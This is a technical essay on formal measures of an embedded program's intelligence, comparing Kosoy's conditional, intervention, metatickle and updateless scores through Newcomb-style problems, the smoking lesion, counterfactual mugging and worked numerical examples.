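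If Ω predicts accurately, finding a one-boxing program in the robot means that B1 is full, and finding a two-boxing program means that it is empty. The scores conditional on finding each program are 0.9 and 0.1, respectively. Inserting a program comes too late to affect the boxes, so the chance $q$ that B1 is full is the same for both programs. It depends on which program Ω expected in the ordinary course of history, which doesn't include the insertion.

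| Score | Takes B1 only | Takes both |
|---|---|---|
| $I_{EDT}$, accurate predictor | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| $I_{CDT}$ | $0.9q$ | $0.9q + 0.1$ |
| $I_{CDT}$ with $q = 0.5$ | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The two-boxing program scores 0.1 higher than the one-boxing program for every value of $q$. But among robots that got their programs in the ordinary way, one-boxers receive 0.9 and two-boxers receive 0.1.

Ω doesn't have to be very accurate for this to matter. If it is right with probability $r$ about either kind of program, one-boxing has a conditional score of $0.9r$ and two-boxing has $0.9(1-r) + 0.1$, so one-boxing leads when $r$ exceeds 5/9, or about 56%. Everitt and colleagues think problems with this structure are fairly common, because spouses, employers and parents often predict people substantially better than chance. A predictor with access to an AI's source code could be even more accurate.

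The unicorns and Ω both make $Q$ more likely in some universes than in others through the factor $P(Q \mid H, x)$, so deleting that factor removes both effects. But the unicorns install the trivial program because they happen to like it, whereas Ω fills the box because of what the program is going to do, and it is much less obvious that a measure of intelligence should ignore Ω's effect.

If Ω inspects the robot after $t$ and before filling the boxes, it sees the inserted program, and $I_{CDT}$ also gives 0.9 and 0.1. The best program by this measure would therefore take one box from predictors who inspected it after $t$ and both boxes from predictors who made their predictions earlier.

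Everitt and colleagues describe a causal agent with the same quirk. In Newcomb's problem with the usual amounts, she can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines her $2,000 if she takes both boxes. If she gets the offer before the prediction, she signs, takes one box, and usually ends up $700,000 ahead. If she gets it after the prediction, she sees no point in signing, takes both boxes, and usually gets $1,000. An evidential agent takes one box even without a contract.

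Moving $t$ back to before Ω's prediction is a possible fix, but in the 2013 construction an earlier $t$ also leaves less evidence for the hardware model, and a different Ω could always have acted even earlier.

### Whether the predictor merely rewards irrationality

A causal decision theorist can accept all of these numbers and deny that they count against $I_{CDT}$. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, gave the classic reply in 1981 to one-boxers who taunted two-boxers about their poverty. Two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, he wrote, because the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational. On this view, the one-boxing program is the less intelligent of the two, and Ω happens to pay for that. (Kosoy later defended two-boxing in a similar way, from the standpoint of a process that designs programs.)

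Lewis admitted that the reply wouldn't convince his opponents, and he called the result a standoff. He had hoped both sides could agree that a good enough predictor can reward irrationality, whichever theory of rationality is true. But an evidentialist can consistently deny that anyone could predictably reward irrationality as she understands it. If a predictor promises a million to anyone he foresees choosing irrationally by evidential standards, the promise makes that choice excellent news, and therefore rational by those standards, so he can't keep the promise.

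Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, strengthens the causal side with a case called Bluecomb. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if an observer judged yesterday that the agent has blue eyes. Every month, a blue-eyed agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000, while a green-eyed agent takes both and gets $1,000. The blue-eyed agent is richer but makes the worse decision, since she leaves $1,000 behind each time. Wells argues that the same is true of Newcomb's problem if the predictor uses a brain scan, because one-boxers tend to have some neural property that the scan detects, and they owe their money to that property rather than to good decisions.

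Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls this kind of reply the "opportunity defence". It depends on the claim that a two-boxer who got $1,000 never had the chance to get more. Ahmed attacks that claim with an example from the free will debate that goes back to Harry Frankfurt. Black has put a chip in Jones's brain that detects a pattern that always occurs a few seconds before Jones decides to vote for McCain. If the pattern occurs, Black makes Jones vote for Obama instead. Jones votes for Obama of his own accord, and Black never acts. Many philosophers would still say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

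In Ahmed's next version of the example, Black leaves Jones alone and tampers with the voting machine, so that either button records a vote for Obama. Jones can press the McCain button, but he has no opportunity to record a vote for McCain. In the last version, the O button pays $1,000 and the M button pays nothing, but if the chip detects the pattern that precedes pressing M, Black reprograms the machine to add $1,000,000 whichever button Jones presses. This is a Newcomb problem. By the time Jones chooses, the chip has or hasn't detected the pattern, and pressing O gets him $1,000 more either way.

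Jones presses O and gets $1,000. He had an opportunity to press M, and he had no opportunity to press M without receiving the million. So he had an opportunity to get the million and can't claim otherwise. Ahmed himself says this argument should persuade only people who agree that Jones lacked an opportunity in the original example. The argument also removes only one defence of two-boxing and doesn't show that one-boxing is right.

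Wells counters with a case in which both agents face the same fair coin toss and the evidential agent still ends up poorer. A box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, and the agent can take it for free or pay $3,000 for it, though paying gains her nothing. A light gives partial information about both the contents and a prediction of her choice. An evidential agent who has seen the light will want to pay for the box. She foresees this, so she gives up $2,000 to avoid looking. She loses $1,000 a month on average, while a causal agent gains $1,000. *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* disputes this, arguing that the example could describe four different decision problems and that evidential agents do at least as well as causal ones in each.

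Bluecomb seems to me the wrong comparison for program scores. It would fit an Ω that filled B1 whenever the source code contained a certain comment, and $I_{CDT}$ correctly gives no credit for a comment. But an Ω that works out which boxes the program would take responds to the program's policy, which is what Legg and Hutter set out to score.

### What a program can learn from its own existence

Kosoy also objects that programs that score well on $I_{CDT}$ can't deduce anything about the universe from their own properties, because the measure treats those properties as the result of a miracle. These programs lose useful information, since a program's existence is sometimes good evidence about the universe.

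Suppose a robot needs to reach a charger, which is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The builders survey the room first, identify the correct side 95% of the time, and store their answer in the program. A direct program with "left" in its memory goes left, and earns 1 if the charger is there and 0 if it isn't. A searching program, which the builders install equally often whichever side the charger is on, looks on both sides and always earns 0.7. The direct program's conditional score is 0.95. Under insertion, the stored word "left" is unrelated to the charger's location, so the direct program scores 0.5 and ranks below the searching program, even though 95% of the robots that really contain the direct program reach their charger.

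The charger and the unicorns have the same causal structure, in which something in the universe affects both the program's chances of existing and the utility. A distinction from Gallow's *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news* separates them. An act can bring news that the world is good, or news that the act is in a position to make the world better. Gallow holds that the first kind of news is no reason to perform the act.

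The selection term splits along the same line. Let $b$ be the expected utility under each hypothesis if the memory is empty, and let $e = u - b$ be the improvement that $Q$ makes. With $p$ again the probability of $Q$ under each hypothesis,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,u)}{\mathbf{E}[p]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,b)}{\mathbf{E}[p]} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,e)}{\mathbf{E}[p]}.$$

| Program | News about the world ($b$) | News about the program's usefulness ($e$) |
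|---|---|---|
| Trivial program that unicorns like | +0.776 | 0 |
| Direct program for the charger | 0 | +0.45 |
| Planetary defence program | −0.28 | +0.12 |

The defence program is the one from the asteroid example. Its existence is bad news about the universe, but it is also evidence that there are asteroids for it to stop. $I_{CDT}$ discards both columns, although only the $b$ column is spurious.

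Scoring a program by its expected improvement given that it exists, as in the $e$ column, has two problems, although the scores all look reasonable. The trivial program gets 0, the defence program 0.27 and the direct program 0.95. This approach resembles the conclusion that Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, gives to a two-boxer, that the mark of rationality is creating wealth in the long run and not having it. The first problem is that the score depends on what the program is compared with. When B1 is full, a one-boxing program does 0.9 better than an empty memory and 0.1 worse than a program that takes both boxes. The second is that a program that can only press one button would score very well if people installed it only where that button prevents a disaster.

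A defender of $I_{CDT}$ has a simpler answer, which is that the charger's builders should add the survey result to the prior and then intervene. This gives the direct program its 0.95. I think this is right whenever the designer knows which facts guided the design. It doesn't help if the designer is natural selection, one of Kosoy's own examples. A genome that codes for lungs is good evidence of oxygen, but there is no survey result to add to the prior. Soares hopes that a proper theory of learning from inside the universe would show how a reasoner's own existence should affect its beliefs, and he leaves the question open.

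The blindness has limits, because an inserted program can still look around after $t$, and if it sees a factory it can conclude that there are builders. It is also less of a problem for causal agents that choose one action at a time. In Everitt and colleagues' version, the agent intervenes only on the action she is now considering and treats everything she has already done as evidence. If she petted a kitten yesterday, she now thinks she is more likely to have the parasite. The problem is worse under $I_{CDT}$ because it overwrites the whole memory at once, including whatever the agent had learned by then.

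### What happens after an impossible event

Kosoy concedes that the intervention is unphysical, because the robot's memory ends up holding a different program from the one that the laws of physics would have produced. Soares raises the same problem for a single output, asking what it means to say what "would happen" if an agent did something it doesn't do, when the agent and its environment are both deterministic.

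Sometimes it is clear enough how to insert a program from outside. In a cellular automaton, one can overwrite a patch of cells and apply the usual rule to the new pattern. Kosoy describes a hypothesis as a program that gives the probability of each next state, together with random numbers that determine which state occurs. One can change the state at time $t$ and continue with the same program and random numbers.

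But the hypothesis may give the altered history a probability of zero, and then its predictions about what comes next are untested. Two hypotheses can agree about every history they allow, yet one predicts that ordinary physics continues after an impossible state and the other predicts that the universe stops. No evidence from before $t$ can distinguish them. Ordinary physics probably takes fewer bits to describe than ordinary physics with an extra rule for impossible states, so the first hypothesis should usually get more weight, though I know of no proof of this.

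One also has to fix the hypothesis before inserting $Q$ into the history. If one inserted $Q$ first and then used the whole universal mixture to predict the rest, the mixture would update on the altered history as usual. Hypotheses that had made $Q$ likely would gain weight, which would reintroduce the selection term.

Even that isn't enough, because probabilities over histories don't determine causes. Everitt and colleagues point out that an intervention is undefined until someone specifies a causal graph, which shows which variables influence which. They also show that different graphs can give different answers even when all the observable probabilities are the same. If a modeller treats the contents of B1 as part of a hidden state fixed before $t$, the two programs score $0.9q$ and $0.9q + 0.1$. If the modeller instead treats the contents as a chance event that happens when the program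 opens the box, with probabilities that match the predictor's record, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, as under $I_{EDT}$. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state.

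## Adding an optimising designer to the model

Inserting a program from outside stops the unicorns from counting toward its score, but it also discards any other evidence the program's existence could provide. In April 2013 Kosoy proposed a more selective approach, the metatickle measure $I_{MTDT}$, which again conditions on the program's existence but changes the prior to reflect that something was trying to make the program intelligent. She compared this to a defence of evidential decision theory that philosophers had debated since the early 1980s.

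### The tickle defence

In the smoking lesion problem, Ellery Eells's tickle defence relies on the smoker noticing her craving before she chooses. Suppose 90% of people with the craving have the lesion. Once she has felt the craving, her chance of cancer is $0.9 \cdot 0.99 + 0.1 \cdot 0.01 = 89.2\%$ whether she smokes or not. Abstaining has an expected value of $108,000 and smoking $109,000, so she smokes, as a causal agent would.

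A machine's craving for cigarettes can be written into its code. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* notes that if an agent's utility function has a positive term for cigarettes, the agent can already infer from that term that it has the gene. The theory discussed there doesn't cover agents that can't observe their own utility functions.

Eells also had a more general version, for agents with no obvious craving to notice. As *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel, 1986) describes it, the agent works out which act looks best and begins to incline towards it. She treats the inclination as evidence, recalculates, and repeats this until nothing changes. Eells argued that by then her acts would no longer be evidence about anything she believed they couldn't cause, so evidential and causal decision theory would agree.

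Sobel accepts the claim about evidence but rejects the conclusion. In his Popcorn Problem, a cinema-goer wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. She believes that the cinema flashes a subliminal signal when and only when there is popcorn. She also believes that she will almost certainly not go to the lobby unless the signal influences her. Going would be very good if there is popcorn and very bad if there isn't. Since she is nearly sure there isn't any, she should stay in her seat.

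But going would be excellent news, so the evidential calculation favours it from the start. She notices that she is inclined to go, takes this as evidence of popcorn, and becomes more inclined to go, until she is nearly certain that there is popcorn. Her act then gives her no further evidence, as Eells promised, but only because this reasoning has already led her to the wrong belief.

Richard Jeffrey proposed a related rule, ratificationism, which allows only choices that still look best when the agent supposes she has finally decided on them. It helps in a prisoner's dilemma between two similar people. An evidential prisoner stays silent because her silence is evidence that the other is silent too. But if she supposes that she has already decided on silence, she can take the other's likely silence as given. Confessing would then let her go free, so silence fails the test. In the Popcorn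 Problem, however, the rule gives the wrong answer. If the cinema-goer supposes that she has decided to stay, going after all would still be evidence that the signal had influenced her. Going therefore looks better than staying, so staying fails the test, while going can pass it. By 1983 Jeffrey had concluded that the rule didn't solve every case.

This reasoning is also hard to apply to program scores, because a program that always outputs 0 has no inclinations to monitor, and whoever scores it from outside isn't performing the act. *Non-dominance, third person and non-action Newcomb problems, and metatickles* argues that even ideal evidential and causal agents would hope for different things in some cases where somebody else acts, or nobody does. Someone who hopes to find $Q$ in a robot because $Q$ is a sign of unicorns is in a similar position.

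### From a felt motive to an optimising process

Kosoy therefore puts the missing evidence in the prior. The programmer's knowledge that she chose $Q$ plays the same role as the smoker's craving, though the match with Eells's argument is loose. Kosoy took the word "metatickle" from a brief discussion by Eliezer Yudkowsky and hadn't been able to get the papers behind it.

One could add the programmer to the hardware model, but Kosoy thought this impractical. She returned to the option in *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, noting that if the model were detailed enough to include the programmer, the score would literally be the value of the programmer's decision about what to install. A simpler model allows what she called a "purist" notion of intelligence, separate from the details of who built the agent. In 2013 she wanted something in between, and assumed only a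 generic process $O$ that optimises programs for intelligence with power $\beta$.

$O$ isn't an object located anywhere in the universe. It enters as a change in the weights of hypotheses. Kosoy starts from a hypothesis's quasi-Solomonoff weight, $QS(H)$, and adjusts it according to $\beta$ and the intelligence that the agent's program can be expected to have if $H$ is true. A normalising factor $Z$ makes the new weights add up to 1. The calculations below are original illustrations, and they assume that the adjustment is exponential, the usual form for a preference of adjustable strength:

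$$QS_\beta(H) = \frac{1}{Z}\, QS(H)\; e^{\beta\, \mathbf{E}_H[I(Q)]}$$

If $\beta$ is 0, the weights don't change. If $\beta$ is 30, an extra 0.1 of expected intelligence multiplies a hypothesis's weight by about 20.

The formula needs a measure of intelligence, $I$, and Kosoy uses the one she is trying to define. $I_{MTDT}$ is the solution to

$$I(Q) = \mathbf{E}_{\beta, I}\left[\, U \mid q(\upsilon_t) = Q \,\right],$$

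where the subscripts mean that the expectation uses the new weights, which themselves depend on $I$. The scores determine which universes count for more, and those universes determine the scores. As in Eells's loop, one can start with a guess, recalculate, and hope that the numbers settle.

Kosoy suggested that a fixed-point theorem might show that a solution exists, or that there is only one, but said that she hadn't tried it. With the exponential form, existence is fairly easy to prove. A finite memory holds finitely many programs, and if utility lies between 0 and 1, so does each score. Once programs with no chance of existing are excluded, the right-hand side continuously maps any list of such scores to another. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one list is mapped to itself, but not that there is only one.

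### Does the trivial program still win?

In the earlier two-universe example, the trivial program had a conditional score of 0.884 and the capable one 0.4055. The new measure also depends on what the other robots contain. We assume they all have blank memories, which lead to the same utilities as the trivial program, 0.9 with unicorns and 0.1 without.

The old conditional scores average about 0.495 in the unicorn universe, because half the robots there contain the high-scoring trivial program, and 0.104 in the ordinary universe. The unicorn universe therefore looks better at producing intelligent programs, and the new measure gives it more weight.

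With $\beta = 10$, the first recalculation raises the probability of the unicorn universe from 1% to 33%, and further rounds settle at about 24%. The trivial program now scores 0.90 and the capable one 0.53. This example has exactly one solution for every value of $\beta$, but repeated substitution doesn't always find it. With $\beta = 20$, the probability of the unicorn universe ends up alternating between 2% and 96%, while the solution is 56%. The capable program scores higher than the trivial one only when $\beta$ exceeds about 103, and by then the measure gives the unicorn universe a probability above 90%.

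This is a slightly unfair test, because neither universe contains anyone who picks programs for being good. So let programmers in the ordinary universe install the capable program in 90% of robots, with the trivial program still in one in 10,000 and blank memories in the rest. Leave the unicorn universe and all the utilities as they were. With $\beta = 30$, the equation has three solutions:

| Probability of the unicorn universe | Trivial program's score | Capable program's score |
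|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 0.007% | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 99.6% | 0.90 | 0.52 |

The first row gives the result Kosoy wanted. The trivial program scores poorly, so a universe full of trivial programs doesn't look like the work of an optimiser. That universe loses nearly all its weight, and finding the trivial program is no longer convincing evidence of unicorns. The last row is just as consistent, but there the trivial program scores well, so the unicorns that install it look like excellent optimisers.

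As in the Popcorn Problem, a flattering belief supports itself. Repeated substitution starting from the ordinary conditional scores never reaches the first row, and it doesn't settle on the last row either. If it starts from the scores that the programs get when inserted from outside, it goes straight to the first row. The definition could include that starting point, but the metatickle measure would then depend on the intervention measure to select a solution.

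Kosoy suspected that $I_{MTDT}$ converges in many cases as $\beta$ goes to infinity, and that the unicorn effect is then likely to disappear entirely. In the example with programmers, the effect disappears for the solution in the first row, which exists only if $\beta$ is above about 27. Its scores approach 0.1 and 0.4 as $\beta$ grows. But the solution in the last row persists however large $\beta$ becomes. Both its scores approach 0.9, with the trivial program's slightly higher.

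She was optimistic because, she argued, any account of a highly intelligent $Q$'s origin that doesn't involve something like a real optimising process would need too many bits. That seems right in such cases. A hypothesis in which unicorns happen to love a particular 1,000-bit program may have to specify most of those bits, while an optimiser that would find the program could have a much shorter description. But the program that caused the original problem was trivial, and "unicorns fill robots with zeros" is short. The unicorn universe can therefore lose weight only if its programs score badly, and whether they do depends on the solution.

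The two examples are tiny, and a full universal prior includes many universes with designers, which might remove the bad solution or add others. A different form of adjustment would also change the numbers. But as long as the adjustment applies to whole hypotheses, the probability of each program under each hypothesis stays the same. The trivial program is still 5,000 times as likely in the unicorn universe as in the ordinary one, and the selection term remains, computed with different weights. The planetary defence program already had competent designers, who wrote it because of the asteroids, so its existence is still bad news even if we assume an optimiser.

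The measure keeps the information that insertion discards. In the charger example, if the two sides of the room are otherwise symmetric, the left-hand and right-hand universes have equal expected scores and keep equal weights. The program with "left" in its memory then scores 0.95 for any $\beta$, compared with 0.5 under insertion. Kosoy gave this as her reason for not simply using $I_{CDT}$.

### A predictor that models the optimiser

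Kosoy conceded that the new measure favours two-boxing in one version of Newcomb's problem. As before, B2 always contains 0.1 units of utility, and B1 contains 0.9 if Ω expects a one-boxing program. Ω again makes its prediction before time $t$, but this time by modelling $O$.

Assume $O$ is powerful enough that the program is almost always whichever type scores higher. If one-boxers scored higher, Ω would expect a one-boxer and fill B1. A rare two-boxer would then get 1.0, against 0.9 for one-boxers, which contradicts the assumption. If two-boxers score higher, Ω leaves B1 empty. Two-boxers then get 0.1 and the occasional one-boxer gets nothing, which is consistent. So the self-consistent measure ranks two-boxers first, and nearly every robot gets 0.1 when it could have had 0.9.

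Kosoy defended this result by arguing that the program would gain nothing by taking one box. Doing so would only mean that $O$ had produced a fluke, and since Ω can't foresee flukes, B1 would be empty anyway. She also argued that $O$ is doing its job, which is to maximise intelligence, not utility. She compared it to the philosophy students Yudkowsky likes to describe, who would rather win the argument than the money. If Ω had promised utility on condition that someone made the program stupid, nobody would find it paradoxical that stupid programs did well.

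This resembles Lewis's complaint that the predictor rewards only the irrational. One-boxers usually answer that a predictor isn't discriminating against rationality if its rewards depend only on the final decision and not on how the agent reached it. Kosoy thought this answer fails here, because for $O$ the program itself is the final decision.

The first half of her defence is stronger than the second. Given that Ω can't see flukes, a one-boxing program finds an empty box. If Ω could foresee the actual program, flukes included, conditioning on a one-boxer would again mean a full box, and one-boxers would score 0.9. The second half, the appeal to $O$'s job, assumes that we already understand intelligence, when the equation was supposed to define it. A programmer who cares about utility could fairly ask why she should want the kind of intelligence that $O$ maximises.

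Timing still matters, as it did under $I_{CDT}$. If Ω prepares the boxes after time $t$, when the program already exists, the highest-scoring programs take one box, other things being equal.

### Several agents, and working backwards to a utility function

Kosoy extended the measure to several agents, each with its own program, utility function and score. The new prior assumes an optimising process for every agent, so the single equation becomes a system in which each agent's score depends on the others'. The scores define a game, and she proposed studying its Nash equilibria, the combinations of programs in which no agent would score higher if only its own program changed. With several values of $\beta$, the limit of perfect optimisation may depend on how fast each value grows relative to the others.

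She also proposed running the measure backwards. Normally one fixes a utility function and looks for an agent that scores well on it. To find out what an existing person wants, one could fix the person and look for the utility function. Call the person Alice. Before looking at her, give each candidate utility function $U$ a weight based on the length of a program that computes it, as in the universal prior. Then ask how likely it is that an optimiser of power $\beta$, working towards $U$, would have produced someone like Alice:

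$$P(U \mid \text{Alice}) \propto 2^{-L(U)}\; P_{\beta, U}(\text{Alice})$$

The result, $U^*$, is the average of the candidate utility functions under these updated weights. The average might not converge, so Kosoy suggested allowing only utility functions with values between 0 and 1. Letting $\beta$ go to infinity would be a mistake, because it would assume that Alice is perfectly designed to get what she wants, and people aren't. Kosoy tentatively proposed treating $\beta$ as unknown too, with its own simplicity prior.

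The process that produced Alice was mostly natural selection, which favours genes that spread. If the method correctly identified what that process had optimised for, it might return something closer to reproductive success than to anything Alice cares about.

Kosoy didn't develop the metatickle measure much further. In February 2014, *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* mentioned it only briefly, as an approach she had tried after her first attempt to use updateless decision theory was unsatisfactory. She then went back to updateless decision theory, this time with a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that a reasoner hasn't yet proved or refuted.

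## Scoring a program under logical uncertainty

The conditional and metatickle measures both let a program's existence change how much each universe counts. Updateless decision theory suggests keeping these weights fixed and asking how well each possible universe would go if whatever fills the robot's memory had produced $Q$. In a universe with fixed laws, that process either produces $Q$ or it doesn't, but a person can know the laws without having worked out everything that follows from them. *Logical Uncertainty* gives the example of whether the googolth digit of pi is odd. Mathematics determines the answer, but a probability of one half seems reasonable for anyone who hasn't calculated it. Kosoy's updateless measures use this kind of ignorance to suppose that a universe contains a program even if its laws rule the program out.

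### Two predictors with limited time

She first tried this in *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*. The program $R$ gives a universe's laws, and the random numbers $\eta$ settle its chance events. Together they determine the whole history, including the robot's memory at time $t$ and the utility $U$.

Kosoy then defines two predictors of $U$. One, $U_T$, is the best program that reads $R$ and $\eta$ and answers within $T$ steps, where "best" means having the smallest average squared error under the quasi-Solomonoff distribution. The other, $U^*_T$, has the same time limit but is also told which program is in the memory. The gain from being told, averaged over universes that contain $Q$, is

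$$u(Q,T) = \mathbf{E}_{QS}\left[\, U^*_T(R,\eta,Q) - U_T(R,\eta) \mid q(\upsilon_t) = Q \,\right].$$

If $T$ is very small, the gain vanishes because neither predictor has time to process its input. It also vanishes if $T$ is very large, because $U_T$ can then run the universe up to time $t$ and find $Q$ in the memory. For intermediate $T$, there may be enough time to work out what $Q$ would achieve but not that the memory holds $Q$. Kosoy picks the time $T^*$ that maximizes the gain.

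Kosoy didn't use this largest gain as the program's score because she decided that comparing the gains of different programs wasn't sensible. She didn't explain why, but one reason is that each program has a different baseline. Suppose one program exists in universes where the uninformed predictor expects a utility of 0.8, and learning of the program raises this to 0.85. Another exists in universes where the prediction rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The second has four times the gain, but this depends as much on the universes it exists in as on the program itself. The two gains may also belong to different values of $T^*$.

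She therefore defined only what it means for a program $Q$ to be "maximally UDT-intelligent". The informed predictor gets $T^*$ steps to make a prediction for each universe that contains $Q$, on the assumption that the memory holds some other program instead. $Q$ passes if no alternative leads to a higher average prediction. In other words, $Q$ must be the best program for the sort of universe that gives rise to $Q$. The test doesn't rank the programs that fail, and Kosoy had no proof that any program passes.

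A further difficulty, which she doesn't discuss, is that the informed predictor was chosen for its accuracy when given true reports, but the test gives it false ones. The definition doesn't penalise bad answers to false reports, so the predictions make sense only to the extent that a predictor short of time can't tell which reports are false.

### Probabilities for unproved statements

In February 2014, *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* replaced the time limit with explicit probabilities for mathematical statements. Kosoy credits the method to Benja Fallenstein. Fix a formal system $F$, meaning a language with axioms and rules of proof, and toss a fair coin for every statement in it. Heads makes the statement true and tails makes it false. If the result contains a contradiction of length $D$ or less, toss all the coins again. The probability of a statement $s$ is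 the chance that it is true in an assignment that survives:

$$P_D(s) := P_0(s \mid \text{the assignment contains no contradiction of length} \le D)$$

$P_0$ is the distribution of the original coin tosses, and Kosoy calls $D$ the depth of analysis.

Let $s$ be "the program outputs 1" and $r$ be "the light comes on". Before any analysis, the four combinations of true and false are equally likely. Suppose that at depth 50, assuming the program outputs 1 while the light stays off leads to a contradiction. Three combinations remain, so $s$ has probability 1/3, $r$ has probability 2/3, and $r$ is certain given $s$. Suppose that at depth 400, assuming only that the program outputs 1 also leads to a contradiction. The probability of $s$ then drops to 0, and that of $r$ returns to 1/2.

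Any statement that $F$ can prove eventually gets a probability of 1, and any statement it can refute eventually gets 0. A statement longer than $D$ symbols stays at 1/2, because it can't appear in a contradiction that short.

Utility is a number and not a statement, so Kosoy writes it in binary and treats each digit as a statement:

$$E_D(X) := \sum_k 2^{-k}\, P_D(\text{the } k\text{-th binary digit of } X \text{ is } 1)$$

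For example, 0.6875 is 0.1011 in binary. If no digits are known and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected value is 0.5. Once the first two digits are known, it is 0.625, and knowing all of them gives the exact value. A commenter asked why Kosoy didn't multiply each possible value by its probability and add the results. She replied that the claim that $X$ equals some very long fraction is a very long statement, so it would get a probability of 1/2. Infinitely many other such claims would too, and the sum would diverge.

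### Stopping just before the refutation

Let $A$ be a decision algorithm and $c$ one of its possible outputs. The value of $c$ at depth $D$ is the expected utility on the supposition that $A$ produces $c$:

$$V_D(c, A; U) := E_D(U \mid \text{“}A \text{ produces } c\text{”})$$

This is defined only while the supposition that $A$ outputs $c$ has a positive probability. At greater depth, we learn more about what would follow from $c$, but we may also learn that $A$ never outputs $c$. Kosoy therefore uses the greatest depth at which $c$ is still possible. In the example with the light, that is depth 399, where the light is certain to come on if the program outputs 1. If no depth rules $c$ out, the value is the limit as $D$ goes to infinity. For the output that $A$ actually produces, this limit is the true utility, as long as $F$ can determine each of its digits.

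In a simple model of Newcomb's problem, a little analysis shows that a one-boxing algorithm gets $1,000,000 and a two-boxing algorithm gets $1,000, but finding out which kind of algorithm $A$ is takes far more. The values are therefore $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, even though one of these outcomes is mathematically impossible.

For the intelligence measure, the hypothesis $H$ takes the place of the decision algorithm, and the program it puts into the robot takes the place of the output. Write $Y_H$ for the history that $H$ computes, $q(Y_H)$ for the program read off that history, and $E_{\max}$ for the expectation at the greatest usable depth. Then

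$$I_{UDT}(Q) := \sum_H QS(H)\; E_{\max}\left[\, U(Y_H) \mid \text{“}q(Y_H) = Q\text{”} \,\right].$$

The measure differs from ordinary updateless decision theory in that the algorithm making the decision is uncertain, since each hypothesis describes a different one. She thinks this is realistic, because a decision-maker doesn't know its own algorithm.

### The two universes again

The conditional measure weights each hypothesis $H$ by $QS(H \mid Q)$. The updateless measure uses $QS(H)$, so learning which hypotheses contain $Q$ doesn't change their weights.

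In the earlier example, a unicorn universe had a prior weight of 0.01 and an ordinary universe had 0.99. Chance decided which program was in the robot, but the 2014 hypotheses each compute a single history. So we have to treat each universe as a family of hypotheses that differ in how the chance events turn out.

The conditional measure keeps only the histories that contain the trivial program, and most of their weight belongs to the unicorn family. The updateless measure keeps every history and supposes in each that the trivial program is there. If analysis has already shown whether that history has unicorns, the utility is 0.9 where they exist and 0.1 where they don't:

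$$I_{UDT}(\text{trivial}) = 0.01 \cdot 0.9 + 0.99 \cdot 0.1 = 0.108$$

The capable program scores 0.4055, so the measure ranks the programs correctly. The programs get the same scores as when they are inserted from outside, but here no miracle overwrites the memory.

The two measures give different results for the predictor Ω that fills its boxes before time $t$. If a short argument shows that Ω's forecast matches the program, then supposing that the program one-boxes also means supposing that the box is full. One-boxing then scores 0.9 and two-boxing 0.1, whereas insertion always scores two-boxing higher.

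Like insertion, the updateless measure has the weakness of ignoring the evidence a program's existence gives about which hypothesis is true. In the charger example, histories with the charger on the right carry half the weight. If analysis establishes the charger's position first, the program with "left" in its memory fails in all of those histories and scores 0.5, although 95% of the robots that actually contain it succeed.

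Ignoring such evidence is an advantage in a problem called counterfactual mugging. A trustworthy predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for a small payment. On heads, it gives the agent a large reward, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that has seen tails and updates on it has no reason to pay. Suppose the payment lowers utility by 0.1 and the reward raises it by 0.8. With equal weights on the heads and tails hypotheses, a program that would pay gains $0.5 \cdot 0.8 - 0.5 \cdot 0.1 = 0.35$ on average. Kosoy says that the highest-scoring program handles such cases well, other things being equal. They may not be equal, because the program's computations also use resources and have side effects. The measure fails if the agent doesn't exist in the heads universe, because the hardware model in which utility is defined assumes that the agent exists.

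### Spurious correlations between logical facts

Keeping the weights fixed prevents selection between hypotheses, but a spurious correlation can still arise inside a single hypothesis, because supposing that the memory holds $Q$ can change the probabilities of other statements that analysis hasn't settled yet. The example and argument that follow are original to this report, not Kosoy's.

Suppose a hypothesis has deterministic laws, and some process early in its history computes the googolth digit of pi. If the digit is odd, unicorns appear, load the trivial program into every robot, and raise utility to 0.9. If the digit is even, there are no unicorns and somebody loads a different program, but utility would be 0.1 if the trivial program were loaded instead. If the digit is in fact even, the trivial program should score 0.1, because the program in a robot's memory can't change a digit of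 pi.

Its actual score depends on whether analysis first settles the digit or the fact that the memory won't hold the trivial program without unicorns. We assume the utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 are already known at a shallow depth.

| What analysis settles | Last depth at which the trivial program is possible | Its score |
|---|---|---|
| The digit at depth 1,000 and the link at 5,000 | 4,999 | 0.1 |
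| The link at depth 1,000 and the digit at 5,000 | 4,999 | 0.9 |
| The memory's contents at depth 1,000, by a separate argument, with the digit and link still open | 999 | 0.5 |

In the top row, we learn that there are no unicorns before we learn that the trivial program is absent, so we can suppose that the program is present in a universe without them. In the middle row, every surviving truth assignment that puts the trivial program in the memory also makes the digit odd. Once we learn that the digit is even, the trivial program becomes impossible, so the last usable depth is one at which its presence still implies unicorns. In the bottom row, the digit is equally likely to be odd or even whichever program we suppose is present, so the score is the average of 0.9 and 0.1.

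The middle row shows the original fault with a fact of arithmetic in place of a fact about the world. It is milder in one respect, because a hypothesis can't gain weight from the correlation and so can't add more to the score than its prior weight allows. It is worse in another, because the conditional measure penalised far-fetched stories for their length and the coin tosses don't. The claim that a thousand digits in a row are all zeros starts with probability 1/2 and stays there until analysis connects it with claims about the separate digits. If most of the ordinary family's weight belonged to hypotheses with an open question of this kind, the trivial program could score close to 0.9.

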